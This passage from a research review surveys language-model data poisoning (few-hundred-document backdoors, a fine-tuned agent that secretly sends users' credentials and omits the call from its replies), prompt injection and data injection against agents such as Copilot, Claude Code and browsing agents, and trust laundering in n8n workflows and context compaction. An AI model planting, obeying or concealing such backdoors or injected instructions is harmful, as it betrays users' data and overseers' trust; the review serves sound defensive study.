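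The poisoned documents contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. They didn't test any number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

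In the largest run, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%, about 600 times less than the 0.1% in the earlier study. An attacker could easily insert that much text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of each training run. After the same number of poisoned documents, a 13-billion-weight model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as a 600-million-weight model, but the backdoor was about equally effective at making them produce gibberish.

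### Switching languages and dropping refusals

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, whatever their share of the data.

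The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, and each batch provides only one. Poisoned documents scattered across a huge corpus rarely share a batch, so each usually contributes to a separate adjustment.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined success, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Reaching 80% success took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

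A formula fitted to the GPT-3.5 results shows how little the size of the dataset matters:

success rate ≈ (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

*n* is the total number of examples and *k* is the number of poisoned ones. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the *k* needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The formula is better for this comparison than for absolute numbers, because its rounded constants give a *k* that is too low, at 32 to 37. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

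The number of poisoned examples needed is "constant" only for a given way of training. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 at a lower learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. A figure such as 250 therefore applies to one training recipe and one behaviour, and other recipes could have quite different thresholds.

### Why clean data hardly dilutes the poison

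Training changes weights in response to wrong predictions. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, and documents without it produce no error that would correct the planted behaviour, however many are added. They can weaken the behaviour only indirectly, by changing weights that it shares with other behaviour.

Larger models also learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible and learned harmful behaviour from very little exposure. This could offset any dilution from their larger training corpora, but it can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping the model the same size, and the attack worked about equally well.

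Not every attack follows this pattern. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that shifts a model's attitude towards a chosen subject, and reports that its success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. That comparison alone is weak evidence, since 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been enough for the full effect. A better test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary only the number of clean ones.

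Two theories from 2026 use models simple enough to solve exactly. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) consider a two-class classifier. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share *p* of the examples in one class and mislabels them. They ask how strong the trigger must be as *p* shrinks.

In a linear classifier, training tilts the model towards the trigger by an amount proportional to *p* × α. An input with the trigger then lies a distance α in that direction, so the total push towards the wrong label is proportional to *p*α². A classifier that can learn a new feature does more with the same poison. It develops a detector that responds to the square of the trigger, and the push becomes proportional to *p*α⁴. To keep the push the same, the attacker needs

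- α ∝ p^(−1/2) for the linear classifier
- α ∝ p^(−1/4) for the one that learns a feature

If the poison becomes 10,000 times rarer, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. Neural networks are therefore easier to poison because they can learn features, the same ability that makes them useful.

The derivation assumes Gaussian noise, unlimited data and a single squared unit that already points at the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let the unit find its own direction, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible alignment, so the last assumption is not too far off. They present the result as a theoretical counterpart to the finding of Souly and colleagues, but it doesn't quite predict that the number of documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows. If the corpus grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same,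 the trigger has to become about twice as strong, compared with 4.5 times as strong in a linear model. It is also unclear what a phrase's "strength" would be in a language model.

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, when the number of input features grows in proportion to the number of examples. They prove, for one standard loss function, that a trigger works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least, because clean examples contain little signal there to counteract it. A plausible equivalent of such a direction in text is a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary writing. Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply the same result, although their text states the relationship backwards.

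Flynn and colleagues also found that a trigger can be too strong. They varied its strength in the training data but kept it fixed during the attack, as it would be for a sticker on a road sign. Beyond a certain training strength, the poisoned examples became so easy to classify that the model learned less from them, and the attack got weaker. The image classifier ResNet-18 behaved the same way, although it falls outside the theory's assumptions. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, a stronger trigger generally helps because it is equally strong in training and in the attack.

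Both theories are about classifiers and treat poisoned data as a share of the training set, so at best they explain why a backdoor needs little poisoned data. They don't explain why the threshold is 100 to 250 documents.

### A tool call that the user never hears about

A backdoor in an agent can cause an action instead of strange text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to work normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, the agent made the tool call the user wanted and a second one that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The attack worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. At the models' most predictable setting, the replies never mentioned the extra call.

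The model learned to leave the upload out of its replies, although the training data included no reward for secrecy. Each poisoned example was a normal conversation with one tool call added, so the reply after the call described only the legitimate work. When the researchers showed the original model the same extra call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses.

Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on the 4-billion-weight model to find out how many poisoned examples it takes to install the backdoor. They counted it as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up about half of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000 examples.

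Other fine-tuning experiments are a better comparison than the 250-document result from Souly and colleagues, whose models were poisoned during pretraining. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports over 90% success after poisoning 2% of a model's 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90 of them.

| Experiment | Stage | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
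| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning | Answers in German | 50 to 90 |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | About 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Extra tool call | 750 to 1,000 |

The hidden tool call took roughly ten times as many examples as the simpler behaviours. Its complexity may not be the reason, because the experiments also used different models and training settings, and the learning rate alone made more than a fourfold difference for GPT-3.5. The trigger may matter too. The benign conversations also contained dates, so the model had to learn that one year was special, which is probably harder than learning to respond to a phrase it had never seen.

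Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss was almost the same in all four, so a developer could not have used it to detect the attack.

Clean data instead taught the model when not to act, so an attacker wants plenty of it. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests that lacked the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples were the majority. The benign set varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 conversations, so these experiments are much weaker evidence about dilution than those of Souly and colleagues.

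Standard benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from ones fine-tuned on benign data alone. A program that checked each tool call before it ran caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls were the same, so this is little evidence of how well the program would catch different ones.

### When clean data makes the poison work

In the SilentCall experiments, clean data kept the backdoor hidden but did not install it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the poison had little or no effect until they added clean data.

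Their main experiment relies on the fact that a language model can pick up traits from another copy of itself by training on data that copy wrote, even when the data have nothing to do with those traits. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A fresh copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 from the ordinary model, written for requests with other names or none, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the chosen name and never otherwise.

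Longer training doesn't explain the difference. The model still gave no German answers when it trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. When it trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its answers were in German.

The effect also appeared without one model teaching another:

| Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data added or mixed in |
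| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in German (Qwen3-8B) | 0% | 72% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century, learned from outdated bird names (Qwen3-8B) | At most 10% | 72% |
| Gives misaligned answers, learned from examples of cheating on tests (Qwen3-8B) | 7% | 16% |
| Labels a digit with a white patch as 7 (small image classifier) | 10% | 61% |

All the figures are for inputs with the trigger. The third row is the most worrying result but also the least well supported, because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, and the 16% comes from the point in each run where the rate was highest.

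Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could predict German. Training links German mainly to the task, because the task makes up much more of the input. A chat prompt that contains the name but no number task then has no effect. Clean examples contain the same task without the name or German, so only the name still predicts German.

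They turn this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that a triggered chat prompt brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. Because the constants could be chosen freely, the agreement with the measured 0% and 72% doesn't test the theory. The formula's general shape is better evidence. For example, it implies that unrelated clean data won't help, and the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean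 number lists with general instructions.

The formula may also help explain why the number of poisoned documents matters so much in pretraining. Once there are far more matching clean examples than *c*, the last term almost vanishes and leaves

L ≈ 1 / (1 + c/n_p)

This depends only on the number of poisoned examples. A pretraining corpus contains so much text without the trigger that the models in Souly and colleagues' study may already have had all the contrast they could use. This is speculative, since Clarke and colleagues did not study pretraining. Their formula also doesn't explain why another small model in their experiments, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

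The language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and nearly all trained only a small set of added weights. They still show a weakness in a common safety check. A developer who tests a batch of suspicious data by training a model on that batch alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data. Reading the examples may not help either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

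### What survives the rest of training

Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the one before. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident. In the Llama experiments, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning had almost no effect after 100,000 clean examples.

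A pretrained model also goes through fine-tuning and usually some form of preference training or reinforcement learning before release. The evidence on whether backdoors survive this looks contradictory at first:

- Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the German backdoor, and in Pythia the training almost removed it.
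- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that clean preference training on harmlessness deactivated a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests.
- In the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises it, three of four behaviours planted with 0.1% poison measurably survived fine-tuning and preference training. These were producing gibberish, promoting false beliefs and revealing the prompt. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not persist as strongly.
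- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also used 0.1% poison, and planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent issue a malicious command. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, it survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Later training may mainly remove behaviours that it directly trains against, which would explain these results. Safety training teaches the model to refuse many harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that removes refusals. But it includes nothing about a malicious command that appears only after a rare trigger. If this explanation is right, the experiment with German questions makes backdoors look easier to remove than they would be in practice, because the researchers knew what behaviour they had planted and chose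 the remedy to match.

Larger models may also help the attacker. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports higher attack success in larger models. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, although those backdoors did not come from pretraining.

No published experiment has planted the more dangerous behaviour with only a few hundred documents. In the 250-document result, the planted behaviour was producing gibberish, and the models had at most 13 billion weights and no further training. The agent backdoor that survived a full sequence of later training needed a share of the data about 600 times larger, in even smaller models. Matsuoka likewise argues that the 250-document result makes data-theft attacks more plausible but does not prove that anyone could plant a complex policy for stealing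 data in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and nobody has shown a complex planted behaviour surviving full post-training in a model of frontier size.

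## How does one injected instruction take over an agent?

Unlike data poisoning, prompt injection works on a trained model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker writes an instruction where an agent will read it, and if the model follows it, the harness carries out the attacker's request with the user's permissions.

### One stream of tokens

The model receives everything in its context window as a single sequence of tokens. Marker tokens show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are also input, processed by the same layers as every other token, and nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in a web page from affecting the next tool call just as the user's request does. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this lack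 of an enforced boundary.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with buffer overflows and SQL injection, in which data and commands also share one channel. Old telephone networks had the same weakness because they carried control tones on the voice line, where people could imitate them.

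Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program fixes the structure of the query before filling in the user's input, so the database can treat that input only as a value. This works because SQL has an exact grammar, whereas in English the same words can be a command or plain material depending on who wrote them. "Please send me the report" is an order when the user types it, and something to summarise when it appears in a colleague's e-mail. The model also can't ignore every instruction in its material, since people ask agents to follow a manual or deal with the requests in their inbox.

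Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that models don't reliably keep instructions and data apart, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably fixes this. They conclude that something outside the model has to enforce the separation. The measurements don't rule out a better training method in future, but no current method guarantees the separation.

### A sentence in a mailbox

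Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's e-mail. The harness adds ten messages to the context. One is a newsletter containing an instruction for any AI assistant to put this newsletter at the top of its summary. The model may well ignore the instruction. If it doesn't, the user gets a slightly odd summary and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

The newsletter gave the assistant no new abilities. It only redirected one that the assistant already had, so the possible damage depends on what else the assistant can do:

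| What the assistant can do | What an injected sentence could affect |
| --- | --- |
| Write a summary | What the user learns about the day's messages |
| Search the whole mailbox | Which private messages enter the context |
| Send e-mail or open web addresses | Whether private text leaves the organisation |
| Delete messages | The user's records |
| Save notes to long-term memory | Later sessions |

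An agent that can both search and send is much more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. The mail server can't distinguish an injected request from a legitimate one, because both come from the user's assistant with the user's credentials. For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues treat prompt injection in agents as an authorisation problem. An agent that follows an injected sentence takes an action that nobody entitled to request it had requested, rather than just producing bad text as a chatbot would.

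### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's e-mails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending an employee a single e-mail. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The e-mail has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents. The instructions in the e-mail then lead Copilot to put confidential details into its answer, in a form that makes the employee's software send them to the attacker when it displays the answer. The employee doesn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything. The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, which could include any message or file the employee was allowed to read.

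Copilot couldn't send e-mail by itself, but the program that displayed its answers could pass data to an outsider. A list of Copilot's tools would not have revealed this route. The researchers also got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links, and its list of approved sites.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to Matsuoka. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in Spain's official register of flaws, classifies it as command injection, a category that predates language models. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft said that nobody had used the flaw in a real attack (SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability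 enabled data exfiltration*).

EchoLeak shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but not that it harmed anyone. The attacker's control was also limited, because they had to choose the action when they wrote the e-mail.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to their Gmail accounts. Hidden text in an e-mail made the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside web address. Matsuoka points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

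### Defences inside the model

The most direct defence is to train the model to prioritise instructions from the system prompt over those from the user, and the user's over those from a web page. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, an older model trained this way, in which known attacks still succeeded about 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another. Other defences add reminders to the prompt, train the model on examples of attacks, or use a second model to screen incoming text.

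Many of these defences seemed to work very well until they faced determined attackers. Researchers usually tested a defence on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep revising the text until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks in this way. They used automated methods that repeatedly propose a text, score the result and improve on it, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

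| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
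| PIGuard | Also a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Reminding the model of the user's task helped little because successful attacks often presented the harmful step as part of that task. Similarly, detectors failed because many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block much legitimate mail. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

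MELON, one of these defences, runs the model a second time with only the task of summarising the outside text. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the text, rather than the user's request, probably caused the call. This assumes that an injected instruction works the same way in both runs, but the automated search found some that don't, by chance and without any information about the defence.

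On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands automated attacks may therefore still fail against human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken, so these percentages don't measure the risk to an ordinary user. They deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score after each try. They warn against comparing the defences by their scores because the test conditions differed. They still consider detectors useful against careless or opportunistic attackers.

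### How much have the models improved?

Several of the study's researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these developers needed little persuading that the risk was real. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic treats a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

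Developers have responded by continuing to train the models and adding more checks around them. Anthropic now runs detectors on tool results before the model acts on them. In Claude Code, a second classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both checks.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, and the press has reported many of them. The Decoder covers Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Opus 5 in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6 and 4.8.

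| Model | Test | Attacker's tries | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| | | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 200 | 0% |
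| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browsing | Rate per try | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browsing | Not stated | 0% of 129 scenarios |

Attack success rates from different tests can't be compared directly. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.5 without safeguards succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8 in a later test. The later test was probably harder, because each new generation tested in it did better than the last. Results also depend heavily on the setting. The same model that never failed in restricted coding tasks failed in most cases when it had to operate a screen.

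Comparisons within the same test show progress. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) matched or beat its predecessor in every injection test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

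OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. VentureBeat found that the company's GPT-5.5 report covered only known attacks through one kind of connection. For GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often (TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)).

The best recent numbers also need some caution. If attacks worked in 1% of browsing scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successes about a quarter of the time. The Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan chose from its public competitions, favouring attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic acknowledges that models attacked in those competitions tend to score worse, because people wrote many of the attacks specifically for them.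 Newer models have an advantage because nobody had attacked them yet when the collection was made. Nasr and colleagues found much the same weakness in older tests, although the Gray Swan attacks came from skilled people who were trying to win.

### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can repeat an injection in two ways, by trying many texts on one target or by sending one text to many targets.

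In Gray Swan's tests against Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every try were independent, the rate would rise to 38% with ten tries and 99% with a hundred. Repetition helps the attacker less than that, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack while almost every attack fails in others. An operator therefore can't work out the risk from repeated attacks using the single-try rate, and needs tests with many tries. It also matters whether a published rate counts tries or scenarios, because a rate of 0.5% per try could come from a few scenarios that fail often or from many that fail occasionally.

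Sending one text to many people costs almost nothing. Thousands of people use the same model with the same safeguards, so a text that takes over one agent may take over the others too. An overall success rate of 0.5% could mean that each text works in about five of every 1,000 inboxes, but it could also mean that one text in 200 works nearly every time. Anthropic warns in its card for Fable 5.1 that the same e-mail, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every agent that summarises it.

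The attacker can also test the injected instruction before sending it. Anyone can subscribe to a public assistant, connect it to their own mailbox, and revise the text until it works, so the intended victims see only the finished version.

A low success rate makes attacks slower and more expensive, and failed attempts give the operator a chance to notice and respond. But it doesn't limit what a successful attempt can do.

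### False data instead of commands

All of these defences assume that the attacker's text contains an instruction, but in July 2026 Choi and colleagues showed that an attack can work without one.

They divide the context into the instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. In an e-mail, the sender's address is trusted data, because the mail system supplies it, while the body is untrusted because the sender can write anything there. The attacker can only add some text *A* to the untrusted part. In ordinary prompt injection, the model then behaves as if *A* belonged to the instructions:

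LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the model behaves as if *A* belonged to the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

A model might mistake part of an e-mail's body for a separate e-mail from the user's manager. The program that fetched the mail processes it as a single message because it follows exact rules about where a record begins and ends. The model has learned to recognise records by their general appearance, so even a poor imitation can mislead it. LangSec researchers had warned about two programs interpreting the same message differently, but here one of them, the model, has no exact grammar at all.

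Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on commercial agents in three situations:

- A shopper asks a browsing agent to summarise product reviews. A false entry in one review makes the agent click a "Buy" button in the belief that it will load more reviews. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- A programmer tells a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommends. A stranger's comment appears to come from the maintainer, and the agent runs the stranger's command.
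- A programmer asks a coding agent to review a proposed change and accept it if it is sound. The proposal's description makes the agent behave as if it had already inspected the code, and it accepts a malicious change.

The second and third attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. These agents asked for the user's approval first, but they showed an explanation based on the same false data, so approving the action seemed reasonable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

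The researchers tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 with 935 ordinary injections and 108 of the new data injections. With no added defence, 0.2% of the ordinary injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the data injections. An input detector flagged about a third of the ordinary injections and none of the data injections. Another defence used a model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, but 45.4% of the data injections still succeeded. This defence raised an alarm in 14 cases and gave the right reason in only one. The actions did match the request, because the agent was still trying to do what the user wanted.

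The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the ordinary injections came from an existing public benchmark and the data injections were new. A model that resists familiar injections may still fail against an attacker who adapts, as the 12 broken defences did. The data injection result is more informative on its own, since GPT-5.2 was a recent model and about half of the attacks got through. The researchers assumed, though, that the attacker knew how the agent laid out its data, which was easy to discover for some agents and harder for others.

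Data injection is a problem for any defence that filters out instructions, because the injected text may contain none. In the second example, the user sensibly told the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix. That order gives authority to whoever is named as the maintainer in the data, so an attacker who can falsify the name doesn't need to issue a command. A model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would still need a way to tell which data are reliable.

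Random codes can stop some of these attacks. ChatGPT Atlas, a browsing agent, resisted the shopping attack because it labels the buttons on a page with random codes that an outsider can't predict. Adding random codes to the names of data fields reduced the attacks' success rate in the GPT-5.2 tests from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a total, so the item didn't need the right code.

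In separate tests, the researchers removed every character that might imitate a record boundary. This stopped most attacks but also damaged web addresses and file names that the models needed for legitimate work. Only a strict form of information-flow control, which works outside the model, stopped all 108 data injections, but with it the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks.

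## How does a corruption gain authority as it passes through a pipeline?

An injected sentence can pass through a pipeline beyond the agent that first reads it. Each component usually treats the previous component's output as reliable, and nothing records that part of it came from a stranger. Text from a public web form can therefore become a command that runs with the owner's passwords, even though every component works as its designer intended.

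### Two harmless steps

Workflow platforms let companies connect their online services with little programming. For example, a message on a web form can trigger an e-mail reply. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) studies n8n, a platform that more than 230,000 organisations use. n8n stores the passwords and access keys for the services it connects, and it lets users put small formulas into a workflow, such as one that inserts a customer's name into a page.

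n8n's public forms processed these formulas in two steps. The first filled in the formulas that the form's designer had written and treated whatever a visitor had typed as plain text. The second searched the resulting page for formulas and ran any it found. This was harmless as long as the page contained only the designer's formulas, but the second step also ran formulas that visitors had typed and the first step had left as text. Visitors didn't need an account to do this, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. n8n fixed it by removing the second step, which turned out to be unnecessary.

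Inspecting either step alone would not have revealed the problem. Cohen and Fogel call the underlying pattern trust laundering: the text loses the label that marks its source, and each step assumes that its input is as trustworthy as its own settings. They illustrate this with a typical customer-support workflow:

| Step | What it does | How the platform treats the text afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
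| Public form | Receives a name, address and question | Untrusted input |
| Code step | Adds information to the request | Workflow data |
| Formatting step | Writes the reply | Processed data |
| Sending step | Sends the reply with stored credentials | Fully trusted request |

The table shows how labels disappear, but the actual attack was different. The injected formula ran code on the server and obtained the key to all the stored passwords, so the attacker no longer needed the workflow's later steps. The two-step form is better evidence that composition itself can be dangerous.

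### Forbidding formulas or permitting them

n8n ran formulas in a sandbox, a restricted environment that rewrote or blocked constructs known to be dangerous. On 21 December 2025, Cohen and Fogel's company reported a way around it. n8n released a patch two days later, and the company reported another way around it the next day. In January n8n added nine more protections. In February a single formula got past all nine, because it took effect before any of them ran. Other researchers found further gaps during the same months.

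Cohen and Fogel argue that nobody can make such a blocklist complete. The sandbox handled 25 of the 72 kinds of construct in the language behind the formulas, and new versions of the language keep adding more. They used a language model to generate test formulas for the gaps, which reduced the work from months to hours. With an allowlist, the designer lists the few constructs that workflows need, and the platform rejects everything else, including features added to the language later. This is close to LangSec's advice to keep an input language as simple as its job allows.

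They overstate their results when they call them proof that the blocklist approach is unfixable. They confirmed only one of the 47 unhandled constructs as exploitable, and their other evidence is similar failures in older products. Allowlists can fail too, and their own list of broken sandboxes includes a formula evaluator that used one. They therefore consider it essential to run formulas in a separate process that cannot reach the stored passwords. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't have fixed the form, since a visitor's formula could still have read other data in the workflow.

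### An agent's summary of its own history

Cohen and Fogel studied steps that follow fixed rules, and left open what happens when one step is a language model. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined such a step in coding agents. When a long session fills the context window, the harness has a model summarise the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary.

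Before the conversation is summarised, the harness has a separate record of who supplied each message. Some harnesses pass these records to the summarising model intact. Others first merge all the messages into one long text, with a written label before each one. If a web page imitates the label for the user's messages, the text that follows looks like something the user said. The summarising model can then follow its instructions to record the user's wishes and still include the attacker's text among them.

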